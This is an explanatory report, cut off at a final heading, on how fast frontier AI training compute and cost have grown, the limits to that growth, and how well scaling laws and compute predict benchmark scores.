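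Growth rates at individual companies were similar. The training compute of the largest models grew about 5 times a year at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and about 7 times a year at Meta, though the interval around the OpenAI estimate ran from 3 to 10. Sevilla and Roldán recommended 4 to 5 times a year as a summary of recent growth and a starting point for forecasts. They found good evidence that frontier growth had slowed around 2018, but the size of the slowdown depended on how they treated a few outliers.

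Even the slower frontier rate was well above the old large-scale trend of 2.3 times a year, and later models support the faster figure. Epoch AI estimates that training took 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP for GPT-3, from May 2020, and 5 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025. That is a 1,600-fold increase in just over five years, or about 4.2 times a year. At the old trend's rate, doubling every 9.9 months, compute would have grown only 74-fold.

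According to Epoch AI's November 2026 dashboard, the training compute of leading language models has grown 5 times a year since 2020, the same rate as in the 2024 update. Another Epoch AI summary from 2026 adds a 90% interval of 4 to 6 times a year, or a doubling time of 4.6 to 6 months.

The same summary still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run. If the record had kept growing fivefold each year, it would have reached 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by July 2026. Developers may have trained larger models without disclosing their compute, but growth in single runs may also have slowed. OpenAI used to raise training compute about 100-fold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT, and Epoch AI describes GPT-5 as an exception. Epoch AI concluded in its analysis of GPT-5 that growth in training compute had slowed and would probably return to trend, "though perhaps not for long".

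### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

In the hardware formula, training compute grows with the number of chips, the length of the run, the speed of the chips and their utilisation. Epoch AI fitted a separate exponential trend to each of the first three, using 63 models released since 2018 that were in the top ten by compute.

| Source of growth | Growth per year | 80% interval | Share of total |
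|---|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69 times | 1.50–1.91 | 40% |
| Longer training runs | 1.53 times | 1.37–1.71 | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41 times | 1.36–1.48 | 27% |

Because the three factors multiply, Epoch AI calculated their shares from logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. The factor for more chips is 1.69, and its logarithm is 0.52. The logarithms of all three factors add up to 1.29, so the share for more chips is 0.52 / 1.29, or 40%.

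The three rates multiply to 3.6 times a year, less than the 4.2 that Epoch AI measured directly for training compute. The figures differ because some developers disclose the number of chips but not the training time, or the reverse, so each trend is based on a different set of models. Using only the models with all three figures, Epoch AI got 4.3 times a year, which was not statistically significantly different from the direct measurement.

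Utilisation seems to have contributed little. Among the 22 models with a utilisation estimate, it grew by a factor of about 1.1 a year, which would account for about 7% of the growth. Epoch AI left it out because the data were poor.

When Epoch AI restricted the analysis to the five largest models at any time, the share of growth attributed to more chips rose from 40% to 48%, though the difference could be due to chance. Chip speed rises in steps as developers adopt new generations of hardware, so 1.41 times a year is an average over several jumps.

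Power draw gives a rough check on this breakdown. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, the power needed to train frontier models has doubled each year, while their training compute has grown about fourfold a year. More chips draw more power, but a longer run draws the same power for more days, and newer chips perform more operations per watt. Power should therefore grow more slowly than compute, at a rate closer to that of the number of chips.

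Longer training runs may be the first source of compute growth to end. In a separate analysis of 38 leading language models since 2020, Epoch AI found that training time had grown by a factor of 1.4 a year and estimated that it would reach its economic limit around 2027.

### The cost of training

More chips and longer runs cost more money. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, estimated the training costs of 41 models that were in the top ten by compute when they came out. Developers can reuse their chips, so the paper counts only the value the hardware loses during the run, plus electricity. Under the paper's assumptions, hardware loses about 28% of its value in a year because newer chips offer more performance for the same price. A 100-day run would therefore cost about 9% of the hardware's value at the start of the run, plus electricity.

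Measured this way, the cost of the final training run grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. As a check, Cottier and colleagues priced the same kind of run at the rates cloud companies charge to rent chips. These costs were about twice as high on average but grew at nearly the same rate, by a factor of 2.5 a year.

The choice of accounting method matters much more for the cost of a single model. GPT-4's final run cost about $40 million on the paper's main measure, which is the better guide to what the model cost a company that already owned the chips. Buying the hardware would have cost about $800 million, which is how much money a new competitor would have needed at the start.

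Growth in chip-hours explains most of the growth in cost. In Epoch AI's breakdown, more chips and longer runs together multiplied chip-hours by about 2.6 a year (1.69 × 1.53), close to the growth in cost. Faster chips account for much of the difference between the growth in cost and the growth in compute. This comparison is approximate because the two studies cover different models and years.

Training costs may have risen faster in recent years. Epoch AI's dashboard puts growth at 3.5 times a year for cost and 5 times a year for compute. At those rates, a dollar bought about 1.4 times as much training compute each year as the year before. That fits the dashboard's separate estimate that chip performance per dollar has improved 1.49 times a year since 2023.

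Epoch AI's table of individual models gives a similar picture, in 2023 dollars:

| Model | Released | Training compute | Cost of final run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP | $2 million |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | $40 million |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP | $500 million |

From GPT-3 to Grok 4, training compute grew 1,600-fold. Training cost grew 250-fold, or about 2.9 times a year. That rate is higher than the 2.4 times a year that Epoch AI still gives as the long-run trend in cost, but lower than the dashboard's 3.5 times a year.

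None of these figures includes staff or experiments. Cottier and colleagues estimated the full development cost of four models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, and found that research staff, including their equity, made up 29–49% of it and electricity 2–6%. They assumed that developing a model took 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as its final training run. Later spending figures from Denain and Wu suggest that this range was too low, although those figures also cover models that the companies never released.

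Cottier and colleagues projected that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027, assuming that training costs grew by a factor of 2.4 each year from GPT-4 onward. The same calculation gives about $300 million for July 2025. Grok 4, released that month, cost an estimated $500 million to train.

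## How far can the compute trend be trusted?

The estimate of 4 to 5 times a year describes only the growth of compute in past training runs. It is highly sensitive to some changes in method but hardly to others. Whether the growth continues depends on what companies can afford and how many chips the industry can make, so it cannot be determined from a curve fitted to past models.

### Which models count

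The number of models counted as "frontier" has little effect on the estimated growth rate. In their 2024 update for Epoch AI, Sevilla and Roldán repeated the fit with every cutoff from the top 5 to the top 20, and estimated growth in training compute from 2010 to May 2024 stayed between 5.15 and 5.44 times a year.

The rule for choosing large models matters more. Sevilla and colleagues (2022) selected models that used much more compute than the average for their period. Applied to the 2024 data, that rule gives growth of 3.7 times a year, or a doubling time of 6.4 months instead of 5.0.

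The average since 2010 also hides a slowdown. Sevilla and Roldán date it to the start of 2018, with an uncertainty interval from October 2016 to August 2019. Their estimate of growth after the slowdown is 4.2 times a year if two of DeepMind's Go systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, are excluded, and 3.3 times a year if they are included. Five years of growth from Grok 4's level would lead to 6.5 × 10^29 FLOP at the higher rate and 2.0 × 10^29 at the lower one.

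The two AlphaGo systems can change the slope of the trend both before and after the break because the fitted curve consists of two straight lines that must meet there. The systems date from around 2017 and used far more training compute than other models of that time. Including them raises the point where the lines meet, which makes the line before the break steeper and the line after it flatter.

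Sevilla and Roldán left them out because these systems used most of their training compute to simulate games and generate data, which is unusual for a modern model. That is a fair reason, though reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own training data, has since become common for language models too. Under Epoch AI's newer and much lower estimate, AlphaGo Zero would no longer be an outlier, which would also support the 4.2 figure.

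Epoch AI offers one tentative explanation for the slowdown. Before 2018, experiments were small compared with the hardware available, so developers could scale up quickly. Beyond about 10^22 FLOP they needed large dedicated clusters of chips, which took longer to build.

### Which curve fits best?

Sevilla and Roldán compared four curves. A simple exponential is a straight line on a logarithmic chart. A kinked exponential changes slope at a break, and a discontinuous one can also jump there. In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate keeps rising, so the curve would reach infinity at a finite date.

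A more flexible curve always fits past data at least as well, so they scored the curves with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises flexibility:

BIC = k × ln n − 2 × ln L

Here k is the number of parameters in the curve, n is the number of models and L is the likelihood of the data under the fitted curve. Lower scores are better. With 333 notable models, each extra parameter adds ln 333, or 5.8 points, so it has to improve the fit by more than that. For models in the top ten by compute, the results were:

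| Curve | BIC, all models | Recent growth per year | BIC, without the two AlphaGo systems | Recent growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 239.3 | 5.3 times | 222.4 | 5.3 times |
| Kinked | 201.4 | 3.3 times | 201.5 | 4.2 times |
| Discontinuous | 195.1 | 4.4 times | 203.2 | 4.8 times |
| Hyperbolic | 276.1 | – | 261.6 | – |

The evidence for some kind of break is strong. Sevilla and Roldán repeated the comparison on 1,000 random resamples of the data, and both curves with a break beat the simple exponential every time, while the hyperbolic curve never did. But without the AlphaGo systems, the kinked and discontinuous curves are less than two points apart, which is too small a difference to tell whether compute grew 4.2 or 4.8 times a year. For the top ten language models, the same two curves give growth of 5.0 or 6.7 times a year.

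The comparison was much less decisive for notable models as a whole. The simple exponential had the best BIC, but the kinked curve did better in 42% of the resamples, and a test with a weaker penalty for flexibility favoured it (p = 0.01). The kinked curve estimated recent growth at 5.6 times a year, with an interval from 3.9 to more than 100,000. The upper end is implausibly high because the break could fall as late as October 2023, leaving very few models to determine the slope after it. Sevilla and Roldán therefore could not rule out that growth among notable models had accelerated.

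Resampling also cannot detect errors that affect the whole dataset, such as errors in dates. Sevilla told Filan that Epoch AI plots each model at its public release, because outsiders often don't know when training began. A constant delay between training and release would leave the slope unchanged, but a lengthening delay would flatten it. Suppose compute grows fivefold a year for five years while the delay lengthens by six months in total. The releases would span five and a half years, and the chart would show growth of only 4.3 times a year.

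### Testing past forecasts

OpenAI's doubling time of 3.4 months failed badly as a forecast. It implied that training compute would grow about 600-fold between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3, about 400 times the growth estimated at the time.

The forecast depends heavily on the compute estimate for a single model, AlphaGo Zero, and it fails with either the old figure or Epoch AI's newer one. The newer figure implies nearly 500-fold growth by the time of GPT-3, which seems to fit the forecast only because OpenAI calculated its doubling time using the old figure. With the newer figure, the doubling time from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero becomes 5.9 months, which predicts only a 40-fold rise. That forecast is about 12 times too low, whereas the original was too high.

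A growth rate of 4 to 5 times a year is more accurate. Extrapolating from GPT-3 at that rate gives 1 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP for March 2023, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released that month, used 2 × 10^25. But this is a weak test, because Sevilla and Roldán included GPT-4 in the data they used to measure the growth rate.

A fairer test used only models released before GPT-3. Training compute had grown 3.2 times a year among notable models and 6.9 times a year among the top ten. Extending those rates to March 2023 gives a range of about 8 × 10^24 to 7 × 10^25 FLOP. GPT-4 falls inside that range, but a forecaster in 2020, looking less than three years ahead, would have had a high estimate more than eight times the low one.

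The estimate of GPT-4's training compute is too uncertain to confirm a growth rate. Epoch AI labels it "Speculative", which means it could be off by a factor of about 31 in either direction. Training compute could therefore have grown by a factor of anywhere from 1.3 to 15 a year since GPT-3.

At least one person made an accurate forecast of training compute. Filan recalled that around 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a fictional account of the coming years in which the largest model of 2024 used 5 × 10^25 FLOP. This matches Epoch AI's estimate for Gemini Ultra, though the exact match is partly luck because the estimate is so rough.

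### From GPT-4 to late 2026

Estimates for later models suggest slower growth the further the line extends from GPT-4, which Epoch AI's table puts at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Model | Date | Training compute | Growth per year since GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP | 5.0 times |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 3.9 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | By October 2026 | Nearly 10^27 FLOP | About 2.9 times |

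The two Grok figures rest partly on what xAI has chosen to disclose. *Compute-intensive models*, a public table of model data, bases the Grok 3 figure on the training time of a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and on xAI's statements about an earlier model. For Grok 4, Epoch AI started from Grok 3 and assumed how much xAI had scaled up, arriving at 246 million chip-hours. At full speed, about 10^15 operations a second, the chips would perform 8.9 × 10^26 FLOP in that time. The Grok 4 estimate of 5 × 10^26 FLOP therefore implies 56% utilisation, which is above the usual 30–50%, unless xAI did part of the training in a faster number format.

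The training compute figure for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is second-hand. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, cites a New York Times count of nearly an octillion (10^27) calculations. If that count is right, the compute used in the largest known training run only doubled in the 15 months after Grok 4. Growth of 4 to 5 times a year from GPT-4 would have reached 3 × 10^27 to 7 × 10^27 FLOP by October 2026.

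Companies had enough hardware for a run of that size. The largest data centre in 2025 could have trained Grok 4 in about five weeks, based on the monthly capacity given in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025). In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, had the equivalent of 1.5 million H100 chips. At 40% utilisation, a site that size could perform about 5 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days if it did nothing else.

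Grok 5 has been in training at Colossus 2 since at least May 2026, according to a SpaceX filing quoted in Willison (2026). SpaceX, which now owns xAI, had not released the model by early December. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026) that Elon Musk has described two models in training there, with 6 trillion and 10 trillion parameters, without saying which will become Grok 5. Parameter counts alone are not enough to calculate training compute.

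People outside the companies therefore cannot tell whether growth in frontier training compute has slowed overall or only among the models they can see. The same problem affects forecasts of how many large models there will be. Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, but its dataset includes only models whose compute someone can estimate.

### Why has growth been so smooth?

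In 2024 Sevilla told Filan that the straightness of the compute trend line "keeps me awake at night", and offered some guesses about its cause. Hardware efficiency had improved by only about 35% a year, roughly a fifth of the growth in compute measured in orders of magnitude. Longer runs and faster number formats also contributed, but the largest factor was spending. What remains to be explained, then, is mostly why companies raised their budgets so steadily.

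Sevilla's first guess was that companies learn by scaling gradually. A technique that works in a small run may fail in a large one, and a developer that jumps too far ahead risks wasting an expensive run. Sevilla drew on an interview in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called scaling something of an art.

Sevilla also argued that waiting makes a large run cheaper, citing an estimate that GPT-2 cost about $100,000 to train in 2019. In 2024 the researcher Andrej Karpathy trained an equivalent model for about $700. A company that spends its whole budget today gives up much of that saving.

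Both guesses help explain why companies don't leap far above the trend, but not why growth should be 4 to 5 times a year instead of 2 or 10, or what would stop a company from falling below the line, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. The logarithmic chart also makes growth look smoother than it is. On a chart covering ten orders of magnitude, a model with half the expected compute sits only 3% of the chart's height below the line.

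### How long a run can last

Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth in compute since 2018, and there is an economic reason for them to stop getting longer. Suppose a developer wants to finish on a fixed date and has to choose its chips and methods when the run starts. A longer run does more arithmetic, but it starts earlier, with worse chips and methods. If these improve by a factor of g a year, the useful compute from a run of L years is proportional to:

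L × g^(−L)

The best length for a training run is L = 1 / ln g, where g is the combined yearly improvement from algorithms and hardware. Epoch AI assumes that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 3 a year and that hardware performance per dollar improves by a factor of 1.35 a year. This gives g = 4.05 and a best length of 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. The interval around this estimate runs from 6.1 to 14.2 months, largely because estimates of algorithmic progress range from 2 to 6 times a year.

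If training time kept growing at its recent rate of 1.4 times a year, it would reach this limit in May 2027, though any date from August 2025 to September 2029 is plausible. If nothing replaced this source of growth, training compute would then grow 2.9 to 3.6 times a year instead of 4 to 5.

Developers could make up the difference by building clusters faster or spreading a run across several sites. The limit is also less strict than the formula implies, because they can add new chips during a run. Sevilla told Filan that keeping a run going for more than a year would also be technically very challenging.

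### Can companies keep paying?

If the cost of the largest run kept growing by a factor of 3.5 a year from Grok 4's roughly $500 million, a run in July 2030 would cost about $260 billion. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that global capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output.

According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, capital spending at five companies building data centres (Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle) was on track in June 2026 to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. To increase spending further, they would then have to borrow, draw down savings or raise money from investors.

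Lenders have so far been willing to finance AI compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt for infrastructure that Anthropic will use. The company had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced the infrastructure programme. Investors committed $34.5 billion for chips, and the chip company Broadcom promised to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of it. The other $4.5 billion has no such protection and carries 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt.

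This suggests that a lack of money will not stop growth immediately. Later years are less certain, because lenders are relying on Anthropic's revenue continuing to grow and on larger companies absorbing some of the risk. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that compute spending is still growing by a factor of 4 a year at Anthropic and 3 at OpenAI.

### Chip supply and one company's share

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 times in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of Nvidia chips.

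Chip supply has surprised forecasters before. In 2024 Sevilla told Filan that the industry was making about a million H100s a year and could plausibly reach 10 million top-end chips if manufacturers solved shortages of packaging equipment and memory. In 2025 the world's stock of AI chips grew by the equivalent of about 13 million H100s, roughly tripling to 20 million. Those figures include chips from companies other than Nvidia and count each newer, faster chip as several H100s.

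Capacity at a single site matters too, because spreading a run across sites is harder. Epoch AI found that the record for the largest data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown by a factor of 3.3 a year, which is slower than the long-run growth in training compute. In the June 2026 schedule, the record did not rise from July 2026 until October 2027. Colossus 2 has since turned out larger than scheduled, but the next big increases are still due in late 2027 and early 2028.

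If the largest runs grow 4 to 5 times a year and the world's supply of computing power grows 2.5 times, each record run takes a larger fraction of the supply than the last. The compute available for a run, over a given length of time, is the product of three quantities:

world compute × company's share of it × run's share of the company's compute

A company's training runs can grow faster than world compute if the company gains a larger share of that compute or devotes a larger share of its own compute to a single run. Neither share can exceed 100%, and once the company can raise them no further, its runs can grow only as fast as world compute unless they also get longer.

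OpenAI has been raising its share of world compute. According to Epoch AI, its computing power quadrupled in 2025, while the world's tripled. It still had only about 10–15% of the operational total at the end of that year. Epoch AI imagines that OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% and continue to quadruple while the world triples. After t years their combined share is:

20% × (4/3)^t

The share of world compute that the two companies need doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five. If world compute grew only 2.5 times a year, they would need all of it after 3.4 years.

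A company could also use a larger share of its compute for a single training run. If final training runs take about a twentieth of OpenAI's compute, as the 2024 and 2025 figures suggest, the company could in principle raise that to half. This tenfold increase would let the compute used per run grow 5 times a year for a little over three years while total compute grew 2.5 times a year. But it would leave a much smaller share for experiments and for serving customers, who provide the revenue.

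After those reserves run out, global AI spending would have to more than double every year for compute to keep growing fourfold annually, even with better chips. Epoch AI thinks that would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth. Otherwise, compute growth would slow, but compute could still increase for years because even constant spending adds chips to the stock, and each new generation does more arithmetic per dollar.

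## How closely do benchmark scores follow training compute?

Training compute closely predicts a language model's average error on ordinary text if its developer trains it well. It predicts scores on individual benchmarks much less reliably. The link between compute and scores is clearer when researchers combine many benchmarks and compare models within one family, or when they look only at the best scores achieved with a given amount of compute.

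### Scaling laws for prediction error

A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. Its error, called the cross-entropy loss, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss would be 0.69 if the model gave every correct token a probability of 50%, and 0 if it gave every correct token a probability of 100%.

In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues found that this loss falls as a power of training compute C, if the developer chooses the best model size for the budget and has plenty of data:

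L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

The constant C₀ depends on details such as how the developer splits text into tokens. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. The law held over eight orders of magnitude of compute. It can't hold forever, because the loss would then approach zero, and no model can predict every word a person will write.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula with a floor:

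L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from limited parameters, and the third is the extra loss from limited training tokens.

The published constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of dots in a chart, and found that a different curve fitted them much better. One of the original researchers confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected formula is:

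L = 1.82 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2,085 / D^0.366

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the loss above the floor if the developer divides the extra compute between parameters and data in the best way. The two teams disagreed about what that division is. For ten times as much compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended 5.5 times as many parameters and 1.8 times as much data, while Hoffmann and colleagues recommended about 3.2 times as much of both. To test their recommendation, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier and larger model.

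| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Loss from the corrected formula | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 2.00 | 60.0% |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.97 | 67.6% |

The two losses are extrapolations, since both models are larger than any used in the fit, but the scores were measured and differ by 7.6 points at equal compute. Chinchilla still did worse than Gopher in four of MMLU's 57 subjects. A panel of 73 forecasters had expected the best MMLU score in June 2023, more than a year after Chinchilla, to be only 63.4%.

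### How scoring can turn a smooth trend into a jump

A smooth fall in loss doesn't guarantee a smooth rise in a test score, because most tests convert a model's probabilities into right or wrong answers. Suppose an answer is five tokens long and earns a point only if all five are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it earns the point with probability p^5. In the table below, the loss per token halves at each step.

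| Loss per token | Chance that one token is right | Average number right out of five | Chance that all five are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 20% | 1.0 | 0.03% |
| 0.8 | 45% | 2.2 | 2% |
| 0.4 | 67% | 3.4 | 14% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 4.1 | 37% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 4.5 | 61% |

The number of correct tokens rises steadily from the start, but someone who saw only the last column would conclude that the first two models couldn't do the task and that the ability then appeared suddenly. Treating tokens as independent is an approximation, but it is good enough to show how an all-or-nothing scoring rule can hide early gains.

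### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. As training compute increases, the score stays close to chance over a wide range, then rises well above chance. Wei, Tay and colleagues argued that extrapolating from the smaller models could not have predicted such abilities.

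"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" lists dozens of tasks on which models scored near chance until they reached a certain scale, then did much better. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. On MMLU, models trained with about 10^22 FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 × 10^23 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP did much better.

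A benchmark score that stays flat as training compute grows can still rise with more compute. On Word in Context, which tests whether models understand what a word means in a given sentence, the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one example. Its developers suggested that its design might be the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance with a similar design and 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute, about eight times as much as GPT-3.

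Wei and colleagues acknowledged that the thresholds could vary. Google's LaMDA needed about 10^23 FLOP for the same arithmetic test, five times as much as GPT-3, and better data might lower the threshold further. They also warned that scoring rules could hide gradual improvement. On six of the emergent tasks, the loss on the correct answer was already falling with scale among small models whose scores had not improved.

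Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that scoring rules create the sudden jumps in ability. They gave GPT-3 models two-digit multiplications and four-digit additions, then scored the same outputs in two ways. Accuracy jumped for answers of four or five digits, but performance improved smoothly when they counted the wrong tokens in each answer instead. By adding more test questions, they also showed that the small models' accuracy was above chance but had been too low for a short test to detect.

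Over 92% of the abilities that others had labelled emergent on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, appeared under just two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the tasks used those rules. Rescoring the same outputs gives better evidence. LaMDA's jumps on BIG-Bench's multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which gives credit according to the probability a model puts on each option.

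Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), smoother scoring rules remove some jumps, but others remain. For example, the scores of training runs that differ only in their random starting point can fall into two separate groups instead of spreading around an average.

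Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo showed that many jumps in benchmark scores do not require a sudden change inside the model. The jumps still matter, because a sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and people who use models often care about the all-or-nothing score. To predict when that score will rise, a forecaster needs the underlying probabilities for small models and a reliable formula for turning them into scores.

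### Why individual benchmarks are hard to predict

Such a formula is difficult to find even for multiple-choice tests, where the answer may be a single letter. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced the calculation from loss to score for five model families and twelve benchmarks. A tester divides the probability that the model gives to the correct option by the total for all the available options. The option with the largest share is the model's answer.

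A model's score on multiple-choice questions also depends on the probability it gives the wrong options. Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 2% and the most tempting wrong one 1%, with the rest going to text that isn't among the options. A larger model gives them 4% and 5%. The larger model has a lower loss on the right answer because it gives that answer twice the probability, but it gets the question wrong because it gives the wrong option an even higher probability.

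Schaeffer and colleagues measured the effect question by question on ARC Challenge, a science test. At the start of the calculation, the correlation between training compute and the model's result was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. Comparing the result with the wrong options reduced that share to 40%, and converting it to right or wrong lowered the correlations again. Switching to the Brier score hardly helped, because it also depends on the wrong options. Smooth scoring can therefore remove a jump without making the result easy to predict.

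Scores on whole benchmarks can be irregular too, even though random differences between questions might cancel out. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. Scores on only 18 of them (39%) followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On others, larger models did worse, scores rose and then fell, or there was no trend.

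The 39% figure is based on a strict standard. Lourie, Hu and Cho counted a task as irregular if its scores followed a steep S-curve, because such a curve is hard to extrapolate from its flat beginning. Other analysts would call that normal behaviour for a bounded score. The data also came from existing studies with limited ranges of models. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, one set of models showed no trend because their losses were too similar, but a set with a wider range did.

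Some of the instability came from how the experiments were set up. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one study but improved steadily in another, which used different models and a different number of answer choices. On CoQA, a reading test, measuring loss on computer code instead of web pages reversed which of two training datasets looked better.

Prediction can work well under more controlled conditions. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that a simple formula can predict benchmark accuracy directly from training compute. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) explains that many earlier attempts first predicted loss from compute, then accuracy from loss. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), S-curves based on loss predicted accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of 3.6 percentage points. A neural network that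 also used each model's earlier scores reduced the error to 2.0 points.

These results are compatible with those of Lourie, Hu and Cho. A developer who keeps the data and methods fixed can often forecast the next model in a series. An outsider who compares models from different developers doesn't have that advantage. A forecast with a small average error can also still fail badly on a few tasks.

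### Observational scaling laws

Most researchers can't afford to train a series of models just to fit a curve. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) instead uses 77 existing base models from 21 families. A family is a set of models of different sizes that a developer trained in a similar way, such as the three sizes of Llama 2.

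They collected scores on eight benchmarks, including MMLU and tests of programming and mathematics. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that varies most between models, then the combination that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. The first component, which gave some weight to every benchmark, roughly measured general ability and accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. The first three together accounted for about 97%.

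If S is a model's value on a component and C is its training compute, they proposed that:

S ≈ θ × log C + ν

Within a family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, and the fitted line accounted for more than 90% of the variation (R² > 0.9). The line's slope θ and starting level ν differ between families.

Models from different families could get quite different results from the same compute. Suppose two families both improve by 1 unit for each tenfold increase in compute, but one is 0.5 units higher at the same compute. The lower family then needs 10^0.5, or about 3.2, times as much compute to reach the same level. A forecaster who knows only the compute of a model from a new family can't tell which trend line it belongs on.

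The high R² is also weaker evidence than it seems, because many families have only three to five models, and any steady rise across so few points will be close to a straight line. However, Ruan and colleagues avoided the circularity of imputed compute by calculating compute from parameters and tokens.

"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" makes its most striking forecasts from benchmark scores, without using compute. It predicts GPT-4's performance on tasks that require a series of actions, using the model's scores on simpler benchmarks and a curve fitted to models weaker than GPT-3.5. It also shows that some supposedly emergent abilities follow a smooth S-curve when plotted against principal components of benchmark scores, and predicts these abilities from models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. This is good evidence that benchmark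 scores predict each other, but it supports a link with compute only within model families, where compute predicts the components.

### The best attainable score

Developers and users fine-tune base models in thousands of ways, so models with the same pre-training compute can have a wide range of scores. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, asked how high those scores can go. They used about 7,000 model versions, or checkpoints, from 2022 to 2026. About 5,000 already had results from public leaderboards, mainly the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked models that anyone can download, and the researchers tested the rest.

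For each of six benchmarks, they fitted a curve that 98% of the scores should fall on or below at any level of compute:

q(z) = y₀ + H / (1 + e^(−(a + bz)))

Here z is the base-ten logarithm of the base model's pre-training compute. The curve rises from y₀ towards a ceiling of y₀ + H. The parameters a and b set where and how steeply it rises. To keep the curve near the top of the scores, the fitting method penalises a score one point above the curve 49 times as heavily as a score one point below it.

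Zhang and colleagues did not use the highest score, for two main reasons. First, the highest of 200 scores will usually beat the highest of 20, even if both groups of models are equally good, so a popular base model would look better just because more people had fine-tuned it. Second, a single top score can be suspect. One model built on the smallest Llama 3.2, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 0.83 on BBH, a set of hard tasks from BIG-Bench, while the next-best model with the same base scored 0.36. Zhang and colleagues did not investigate this result, but it could have come from training on the test.

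At 10^24 FLOP, about three times GPT-3's training compute, the curves gave these scores:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Attainable score |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 0.828 |
| BBH | Varied hard tasks | 0.700 |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder exam questions than MMLU's | 0.563 |
| MATH Level 5 | Difficult competition mathematics | 0.539 |
| MuSR | Reasoning in several steps | 0.535 |
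| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 0.424 |

The curve shows what skilled or lucky developers achieved, since by definition only about 2% of the models with that much compute did better. A developer should expect a lower score. The 98% figure also counts only models that people chose to publish and test, and including unpublished failures would lower the typical result further.

### Did the curves hold for later models?

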